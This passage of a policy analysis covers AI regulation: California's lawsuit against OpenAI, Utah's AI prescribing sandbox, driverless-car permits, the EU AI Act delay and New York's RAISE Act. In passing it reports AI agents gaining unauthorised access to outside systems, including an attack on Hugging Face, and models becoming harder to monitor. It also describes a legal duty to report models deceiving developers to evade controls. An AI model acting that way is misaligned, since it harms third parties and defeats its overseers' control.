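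These laws have practical advantages. A court can compare OpenAI's public statements about its testing with what happened, which is easier than establishing what its directors considered. The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation under these laws, whereas the memorandum sets no penalties. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court instead counted each misleading statement, for example.

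The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged misconduct and for an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. The order could matter more than the penalties because it would let a judge enforce limits on OpenAI's internal testing, where the committee's authority is unclear.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI is right that other labs have the problem, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. But Pusateri's reply does not answer the allegation that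 OpenAI misled the public about its own tests.

### Whether to reopen the deal

OpenAI defends the restructuring by arguing that its mission still comes first. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* stresses that the Foundation controls the business and that both have the same mission. This accurately describes the formal structure, but it does not address how independently the Foundation uses its control.

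EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, wants Bonta to revisit the agreement. In May 2026 it argued that evidence from Musk's lawsuit showed OpenAI abandoning its charitable mission, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). But neither Bonta nor OpenAI can end the memorandum alone, so the state cannot replace OpenAI's commitments with stronger ones on its own. Bonta's best route would be to show that OpenAI gave the state inaccurate information in 2025, because the decision not to object depended on that information being accurate.

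Not For Private Gain takes a more moderate position. It considers the restructuring a major loss for the public but much better than OpenAI's original proposal, and it focuses on making the existing terms work. It wants OpenAI to publish the contract language defining the committee's approval right, and to disclose what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack and whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It has also called for more resources for the committee and an independent chief executive for the nonprofit. OpenAI could do all of this without changing the memorandum or asking either attorney general for permission.

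## Permits whose conditions change: AI prescribing in Utah and driverless cars in California

California cannot replace the conditions it negotiated with OpenAI unless OpenAI agrees. A regulator that issues permits usually keeps more control, because it can later add conditions, relax them or withdraw the permit. But no government appears to use permits for frontier models in general. As of December 2026, developers need no licence to train a general-purpose model, and China is the only major jurisdiction that comes close to requiring a licence to release one.

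Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This works much like a licence, but it doesn't cover training or models that a company uses only internally. The assessment is mostly about content. For example, a 2024 technical standard requires a model to answer at least 90% of a sample of test questions acceptably, on subjects such as state security and discrimination. India's IT ministry introduced a similar requirement in March 2024, telling large platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable models, but dropped it two weeks later.

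AI developers need permission in fields where the state already decides who may do the work, such as prescribing medicine and driving a taxi.

### How Utah sets a rule aside

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, which grants companies temporary waivers from particular rules while the state studies the results. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires the head of the agency responsible for the rule to sign the waiver agreement too. An agreement initially lasts at most 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. If the office doesn't extend it, the waiver lapses and the rule applies again.

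On 5 October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began using the sandbox to prescribe acne treatments to adults. Its system scores a patient's acne from photographs, considers their medical history and chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Utah normally requires a licensed prescriber. The state has promised only that it won't enforce certain professional rules against Nolla and its clinicians for this service, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue.

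Physicians' oversight loosens in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 400 | Every prescription, in weekly reviews after the system has issued it |
| 3 | All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus any case with a reported injury or a clinical disagreement |

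To move to the second stage after reaching 100 patients, Nolla must apply to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which decides whether it has met two benchmarks. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives these as at least 95% agreement between the system and the reviewing physicians, and no missed "hard stops". A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the system to hand the patient to a physician. The evidence comes mainly from the physicians' reviews, which Nolla summarises in monthly and quarterly reports.

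The state can also reverse a stage. Nolla must report any severe injury, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription in advance. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the statute gives companies no property right in taking part. The office has less freedom to change the terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties, including Nolla, to sign any change to Nolla's safety protocol. The office could probably get Nolla to sign by threatening to end the agreement.

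### The medical board's objection

In Utah's first AI prescribing pilot, a system from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions that a physician has already written. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension because they feared the system would approve renewals without proper clinical oversight.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician approved every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

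The board still gained some influence. The office later removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and made it harder for the company to leave the first phase. Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. The board cannot stop Nolla from advancing, but the physician gives the board a source of information that the company does not control.

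### Whether 100 patients are enough

The first stage is a weak test of the accuracy of Nolla's system. If the system truly agreed with physicians 93% of the time, it would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement in 100 cases. The hard-stop benchmark depends on even fewer cases. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, a system that misses one such patient in ten would have a 35% chance of catching all ten. Rare injuries are harder still to detect. An injury that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500.

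The office mentions "hundreds of cases" as the basis for advancing. That would help if the office counts renewals or keeps Nolla in the first stage for longer. Another company, Legion Health, faces a stricter test for renewing psychiatric medicines. It needs more than 98% agreement over 250 requests, then 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

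Some difference is reasonable because Nolla's medicines carry little risk. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Physicians still review every case in the second stage, so the first 100 patients determine only whether that review comes before or after the prescription. A hundred cases would be a much weaker basis for relaxing oversight of drugs that can do lasting harm.

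Doctronic's original terms were harder to defend. The pilot covered nearly 200 medications, and the system was to begin renewing prescriptions without direct human oversight after 250 cases, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. That is about 1.25 cases per medication. Utah now requires 250 cases in each group of medications, so cases in one group no longer count towards loosening oversight of another.

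### Relying on the company's figures

Nolla's 95% benchmark is slightly below the agreement rate of more than 96% that the company reported from its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Companies can propose benchmarks, but the state has to approve them. The reviews could also overstate agreement if physicians see the system's recommendation before making their own decision, because they may accept choices they would not have made independently.

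Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raised a broader version of this objection to the Doctronic pilot. It criticised the limited evidence from before the launch and the lack of plans for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own findings. The statute does require the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to audit companies regularly. But after about three months, the office had received only two monthly reports and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office and the company had also agreed to focus on safety data first and collect economic and public health data later. That may have been sensible, but it delayed the evidence the state needed to judge whether the pilot was worthwhile.

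Utah has responded to much of this criticism. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reported that the state announced a network of outside evaluators in October 2026. Utah now plans to have them check companies' claims against anonymised records. Doctronic's terms of service had disclaimed liability for medical harm, and Utah forbids Nolla from doing the same. These are improvements, though Nolla's pilot is too new for outsiders to have checked much of its performance.

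Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned that once customers or regulators have accepted an AI system, its developer may be able to make significant changes with less scrutiny than the original received, according to TechTarget. Better data from the early stages would not solve this problem. Nolla would need permission to add oral medicines, because its exemption covers only the services in its approved proposal. But if it replaced the underlying model, the results from its first 100 patients would be less informative, even if the list of medicines stayed the same.

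### California loosens permits on application

A driverless taxi company in California needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where the company's cars may operate without a driver, first for testing and then for public use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Cities can raise objections with either agency, but neither needs their consent.

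Companies apply when they want to expand. On 21 November 2025, for example, the DMV allowed Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to operate across the Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo still needed the commission's approval to carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

In its best-known decision, on 10 August 2023, the commission let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Previously, Cruise could charge for such rides only at night in part of the city, and Waymo could charge only when a safety driver was on board. San Francisco officials wanted a slower expansion, and the fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. The commission approved the expansion by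 three votes to one. John Reynolds, who voted in favor, had been a lawyer at Cruise. He acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but said he believed the cars could make the roads safer.

California began to reverse the expansion within days. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on 17 August, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

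The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October after finding that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, and they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video but probably had internet problems, and that the staff had failed to tell officials about the dragging. The commission also suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers. Cruise never resumed driverless rides in the state, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024.

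### Waymo loses the freeways

The DMV's action against Waymo in November 2026 was narrower. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled its fleet to update the software and began returning to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another construction closure, near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

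On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, for both testing and public service, because of an "imminent hazard". It noted that the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to fix the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

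The ban has no end date. Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV will then decide whether to lift the ban. As of early December, there was no sign that it had. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and its driverless service continues on ordinary streets.

Waymo stresses that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It also claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). But a good overall average is weak evidence that the cars are safe in construction zones, where they had repeatedly made the same dangerous mistake. The DMV could address the construction-zone problem without shutting down the whole service.

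### Loosening in advance and tightening afterwards

Utah set Nolla's benchmarks before it knew how the system would perform with live patients, which makes it harder for Nolla to argue afterwards that a disappointing result is good enough. San Francisco's officials had no comparable benchmark in 2023, and the commissioners could approve the expansion because they found the technology promising. But fixed benchmarks measure only the problems somebody anticipated. A regulator reviewing an application can consider new problems, such as obstructed fire engines, though the commission heard that evidence and expanded the permits anyway.

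Both states can tighten permits quickly because they don't have to prove their case in court first. The DMV restricted Waymo six days after the Burlingame incident but took 22 days to suspend Cruise after the pedestrian was injured. The difference may be partly due to rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, which let it impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). A regulator that can restrict part of a service has less reason to wait for evidence that justifies suspending all of it.

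To act fast, regulators also need information that the company does not control. Other drivers and the highway patrol could see what Waymo's car was doing, and a video of it spread widely online. A poor acne prescription is much less visible, so Utah depends more on its reviewing physicians, patient complaints and audits.

The product also has to remain under the company's control. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways, and Nolla can send every prescription back to a physician. A licence to release a frontier model could work the same way if customers used the model only through the developer's servers. If the developer had published its weights, withdrawing the licence could stop future releases but not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

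## The European Union postpones part of its AI Act

Utah and California loosen permits one company at a time. In July 2026 the European Union loosened its AI Act for every company that makes certain products by postponing some of the act's main duties. The wording of most of those duties is unchanged, but they will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

### The high-risk rules

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, sets rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and regulates systems it classes as high-risk. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone tools used in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Others are built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys.

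A company that makes a high-risk system must manage the quality of its training data, document how the system works, make it robust and allow for human oversight. It must show that the system meets these rules before selling it. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those built into products. They mainly concern uses of AI, so they would apply to a frontier developer that sold a hiring tool but would not govern whether it could release a new model.

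### Eight months from proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). An omnibus is a law that amends several others, and this one was part of a wider campaign to simplify EU rules. To pass, it needed the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

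Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Opposition had barely grown since March, but abstentions had risen more than sevenfold. Many members may have disliked parts of the compromise without wanting to block it.

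The Council adopted the law on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started.

### What the new law postponed

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed four main dates.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
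| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The change to labelling was small. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated and deepfakes have had to carry a label. The EU postponed only the duty to add machine-readable marks, and only for older systems. The Commission had wanted to give those systems until February 2027, but Parliament and the Council shortened the extension to four months.

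The delay to the high-risk rules will have effects that last beyond the new start date, because the rules don't apply to a system already on the market by then unless its maker later makes significant changes to its design. A company that launches a job-application screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design stays much the same. A rival that launches an identical tool in January 2028 must comply from the first day.

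The original act had a similar exemption, but the postponement extends it to stand-alone systems launched over another 16 months. Software changes often, so many of these systems will probably lose the exemption eventually, and their makers will have a reason to describe each update as minor to keep it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### What it relaxed and what it tightened

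The law also weakened some duties permanently. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must only "take measures to support" that understanding and needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission had wanted to go further by removing the companies' duty and requiring governments to encourage training instead.

The law also stops the act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write comparable requirements into the EU's separate machinery rules by August 2028. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) describes this change as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Supporters argued that two overlapping sets of safety rules would hinder innovation.

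Other changes made the act stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not sell a system designed for either purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on intimate images to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X.

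The law gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now also has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own group's models, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect companies' offices, demand access to their systems and order them to keep documents. If a company resists an investigation, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it continues to resist. For a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion, that is up to about €4.1 million a day.

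The office can also accept a company's promises and make them legally binding. If the company breaks them, the office can fine it and reopen the case. This is stronger than California's framework law, SB 53, under which a company can weaken its promises by publishing the new version with an explanation.

The office needs staff to use these powers. The Commission estimated that its own version of the plan would require the equivalent of 53 full-time employees, 15 of whom could be reassigned from existing staff. The final law requires "adequate resources" for the office, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

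### Who decides when the delay ends

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start after it decided that companies had adequate support for complying, such as technical standards or official guidelines, rather than on fixed dates. Stand-alone systems would have had six months to comply after that decision, and systems built into products 12 months. If the Commission never made the decision, the rules would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

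Parliament and the Council adopted those last-resort dates, so the final law delays the rules for as long as the Commission's plan could have and removes the chance of an earlier start. Under that plan, if the Commission had declared the support adequate on the day the law took effect, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started on 27 January 2027, about ten months earlier than they now will. A decision that early was unlikely, but one in the first half of 2027 would also have shortened the delay.

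Parliament objected to the uncertainty. Its lead committees rejected the Commission's mechanism in March by 101 votes to 9, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). The law firm William Fry noted in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would decide, and it advised its clients to keep preparing. The uncertainty may have helped in one way, since a company that might get only six months' notice has a reason to start early.

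The choice of fixed dates also affected who controlled the delay. Under the Commission's plan, the Commission alone could have ended the delay early, once it judged that there was adequate support. Companies that wanted more time could have focused their lobbying on that decision. They could also have gained from slow work on the standards, which industry experts help to write. With fixed dates, slow work does not automatically give them more time, and neither the Commission nor a standards committee can change the start date alone.

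Parliament and the Council can still pass another postponement. The law's preamble tells the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time "to avoid further delays", but a preamble doesn't create an enforceable duty. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies can make the same case for delay again.

The Commission also kept some discretion over what the rules require. By August 2027 it must specify which high-risk requirements it will limit for products already covered by equally protective safety laws. These limits must not reduce the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's decision within three months.

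### Why the delay was hard to refuse

The act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, a system must be suitably accurate and robust, but the act doesn't say which tests would prove it. European standards bodies are supposed to supply those details in harmonised standards. A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

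The standards were not going to be ready by August 2026. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would check products. Without a delay, companies would have had to follow rules with no agreed way to show that they had complied, and some would have had nobody to check their products. Preparations were still under way in November 2026, when the Commission was consulting on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must make, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

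The missing standards weakened the position of the act's defenders. Either Parliament or the Council could have kept the start date of 2 August by refusing to agree to the postponement. But few people wanted the rules to start without standards, and many supporters of the rules did not want that either.

Late preparations can be enough to postpone a rule like this, even if nobody wins an argument against it. There is no good evidence that anybody delayed the standards deliberately, but the delay still benefited companies that wanted more time. The Commission and the member states cited missing preparations as reasons to postpone, although they were themselves responsible for some of those preparations.

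The approaching deadline also affected the negotiations. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed over which products the act should cover. If the dispute had continued into August, the old dates would have applied. Matheson's *Provisional agreement reached on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* (2026) describes pressure from stakeholders to settle the text before then.

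This pressure made it risky to ask for too much. When Spain proposed a new ban, Belgium supported its aim but warned that it should not slow the omnibus down, according to comments that the Council of the European Union circulated. But everyone who wanted the delay also had a reason to accept others' demands. The final deal included the new bans, fixed dates and the exclusion of machinery. It also kept a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to abolish. Companies that use the exemption from the high-risk rules for a system in a high-risk area must still register it in an EU database, though with less information than before.

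### Lobbying and American pressure

Companies had plenty of contact with the people who wrote the proposal. The European Commission counted 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, 513 to a call for evidence that autumn, and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized businesses. These responses covered its wider digital package as well as AI. The Commission also held "a large number" of bilateral meetings with stakeholders. In July 2025, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the act's main obligations. The Commission immediately ruled out a pause, but four months later it proposed one for the high-risk rules.

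Successful lobbying could explain that sequence, but so could growing alarm about the standards. The clearest acknowledgement of influence concerns a smaller change, the weaker training duty. The law's preamble attributes it partly to "experience shared by stakeholders", without naming them. No comparable evidence shows that a particular company or meeting secured the delay.

The evidence about the US government has the same limits. Shortly before the proposal, an unnamed senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been discussing changes to the AI Act and other digital rules with the Trump administration. This is evidence of contact and makes influence plausible. President Donald Trump has also threatened the EU over its digital rules, warning of "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers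 as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). But that fine was for breaking a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, so the threat is little evidence of why the EU delayed the high-risk rules.

The omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which are the ones that matter most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This counts against the idea that American pressure alone explains the delay. If the US government mainly wanted to protect its leading AI developers from the act, it got much less than it could have hoped for. American pressure may still have played a part, since American companies that sell high-risk systems benefit from the delay.

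Pressure could still affect enforcement, where it would be harder to see. The Commission supervises the largest American developers and negotiates trade with their government. It could respond to a threat by opening fewer investigations or settling for weaker promises, without changing any law.

### The Code of Practice and its first tests

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. They require every developer to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

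A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the act. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, arguing in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still comply with the act and show its compliance in another way.

The omnibus slightly weakened the code. The act had allowed the Commission to give the code general validity throughout the EU, which might have extended it to companies that refused to sign. Parliament and the Council removed that power, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and don't need such approval. The change got far less attention than the postponement, though it concerns the most powerful models.

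The Commission can fine a model's developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and went to developers the Commission did not name. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

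By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the summer's safety incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. California had already sued OpenAI by then, but unlike the Commission, it had not had to wait until August for its enforcement powers.

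The Commission had announced no fine under these rules by early December. This does not yet show that enforcement is weak, since a badly prepared case could fail in court and damage later ones. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Other campaigners have asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. Being able to check those claims would make enforcement more credible even if the Commission rarely imposed fines.

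### Practical necessity or deregulation

Supporters of the omnibus say the delay repairs the Act. *Digital omnibus on AI*, the law firm CMS's analysis of the original proposal, described the proposal's goal as "practical optimisation", not deregulation. The high-risk requirements remain largely intact, and companies may protect people better when they follow clear standards than when they guess what the law requires. The Commission expected the whole proposal to save between €297 million and €433 million, less than €1 for each person in the EU.

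Others saw the wider digital package as an attack on rights, and in November 2025 more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions called on the Commission to stop it. The main objection to delaying the high-risk rules is that people lose protection in the meantime. Rules that start in December 2027 will not help someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects earlier that year, and the system may remain exempt afterwards. The Commission argued that its proposal would not change the act's effect on fundamental rights because the scope and substance of the rules would stay the same, but that effect also depends on when the rules apply.

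Critics also have a strong case on procedure. The Commission published a staff working document on costs and benefits instead of an impact assessment, which normally compares a proposal's likely effects with those of the alternatives. It said the changes were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But Parliament and the Council soon chose a different option by setting fixed dates. They also removed machinery from the high-risk regime, a change the Commission had not proposed and so had not examined in its working document.

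A full assessment might have taken months, and the EU had little time left before August. That is a reasonable excuse for studying the delay only briefly, but a poor one for rushing permanent changes such as the weaker training duty, which did not need to pass by August. The EU could have postponed the high-risk rules in a short emergency law and considered the other changes separately.

The delay looks mostly like a correction, because outsiders could check that the standards were missing. But it went further than the problem required. The high-risk rules will not start early even if the standards are ready early, and products launched in the meantime may never have to comply. The Commission's original mechanism fit the justification better, since it could have ended the delay once companies had what they needed. Parliament could have kept the option of ending the delay early and reduced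 the uncertainty by specifying which standards had to be ready, or by narrowing the exemption for products launched during the delay.

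## New York and Colorado reopen AI laws they had already passed

New York and Colorado went further than the EU by replacing their AI laws as well as postponing them. New York's governor signed a law on frontier models only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Colorado's legislature postponed a law on automated decisions and then repealed it before it applied.

### The RAISE Act before and after

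New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Governor Kathy Hochul received it on 9 December. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul proposed replacing the entire text with the language of California's SB 53. After ten days of talks, Hochul signed the original bill on the understanding that the legislature would soon change it.

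The table compares the bill as passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the agreed replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
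| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90th day after signing, which was 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

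The revenue threshold excludes companies that build powerful models before they sell much. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, as a likely example. The new version still requires these smaller developers to report incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to large developers.

Developers now have much less to report, although the reporting deadline looks unchanged. Under the original bill, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the new version, a developer must report a theft only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. A spokesman for Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that the original wording was meant to close that loophole in California's law.

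The newspaper is nearly right that the new rule records disasters after they happen, but developers must also report one kind of incident even if it injures no one. They must report when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

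The lower penalties weaken the law further. The hypothetical developer from the earlier examples would gain $60 million by skipping its tests, lose $55 million from damage to its reputation, and face a one-in-four chance of a penalty. Its expected loss would have been $57.5 million under the original $10 million maximum and $62.5 million under the original $30 million maximum for a repeat violation, so only the repeat penalty would have deterred it. Under the new $3 million maximum, its expected loss is $55.75 million, which is too low to deter it. The new version also drops the attorney general's express power to seek a court order against a violation, though other state laws may provide that power.

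Legislators won back some of their terms after Hochul's first offer, which had a 15-day reporting deadline and a flat $1 million maximum penalty. The final version also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write rules and demand further reports. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office to operate a frontier model in New York. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the office has no stated power to reject a developer on safety grounds, and the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

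### How New York's governor changes a bill by signing it

New Yorkers call this kind of deal a chapter amendment. The governor signs a bill, and legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill that changes it, usually within about three months. According to Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”*, the talks are closed to the public and the promise is not legally binding. The original bill remains the law until the governor signs the second one.

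Governors once used chapter amendments mainly to fix drafting errors. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) found that Hochul had amended roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate, and had vetoed about one in eight.

A veto threat is powerful because legislators don't override vetoes. The RAISE Act passed each chamber with more than the two-thirds majority needed for an override. But when Bragg and Mellins wrote, Democrats had held veto-proof majorities for three sessions without using them to override a governor of their own party. Richard Gottfried, who spent 52 years in the Assembly, called an override "the nuclear option" and said governors have more power to retaliate.

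Timing also helps the governor, because by custom her office decides when the legislature delivers a bill. The RAISE Act reached her after 180 days. By then it was December, the session was long over, and the sponsors had ten days to negotiate. Blair Horner, a government reform advocate, suggested that the legislature pass important bills in January or February and deliver them at once, so that the governor would have ten days to decide while members were still in Albany and could override a veto.

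A veto would have left New York with no frontier AI law, so the sponsors had more to lose than Hochul did. But she also had reason to avoid a veto, since a poll cited by Transformer found 84% support for the bill. A chapter amendment let her sign the bill and remove the parts she disliked. She was what Tsebelis calls a veto player, and she used her veto power to get the bill rewritten.

After she signed, the legislators could in theory have kept the stronger law by doing nothing. No legislature has tried this, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). Legislators need the governor's signature on hundreds of bills a year, so breaking one promise could jeopardize many other bills. This is the reputational cost in the formula for keeping promises, and here it gave legislators a reason to keep an agreement to loosen a rule.

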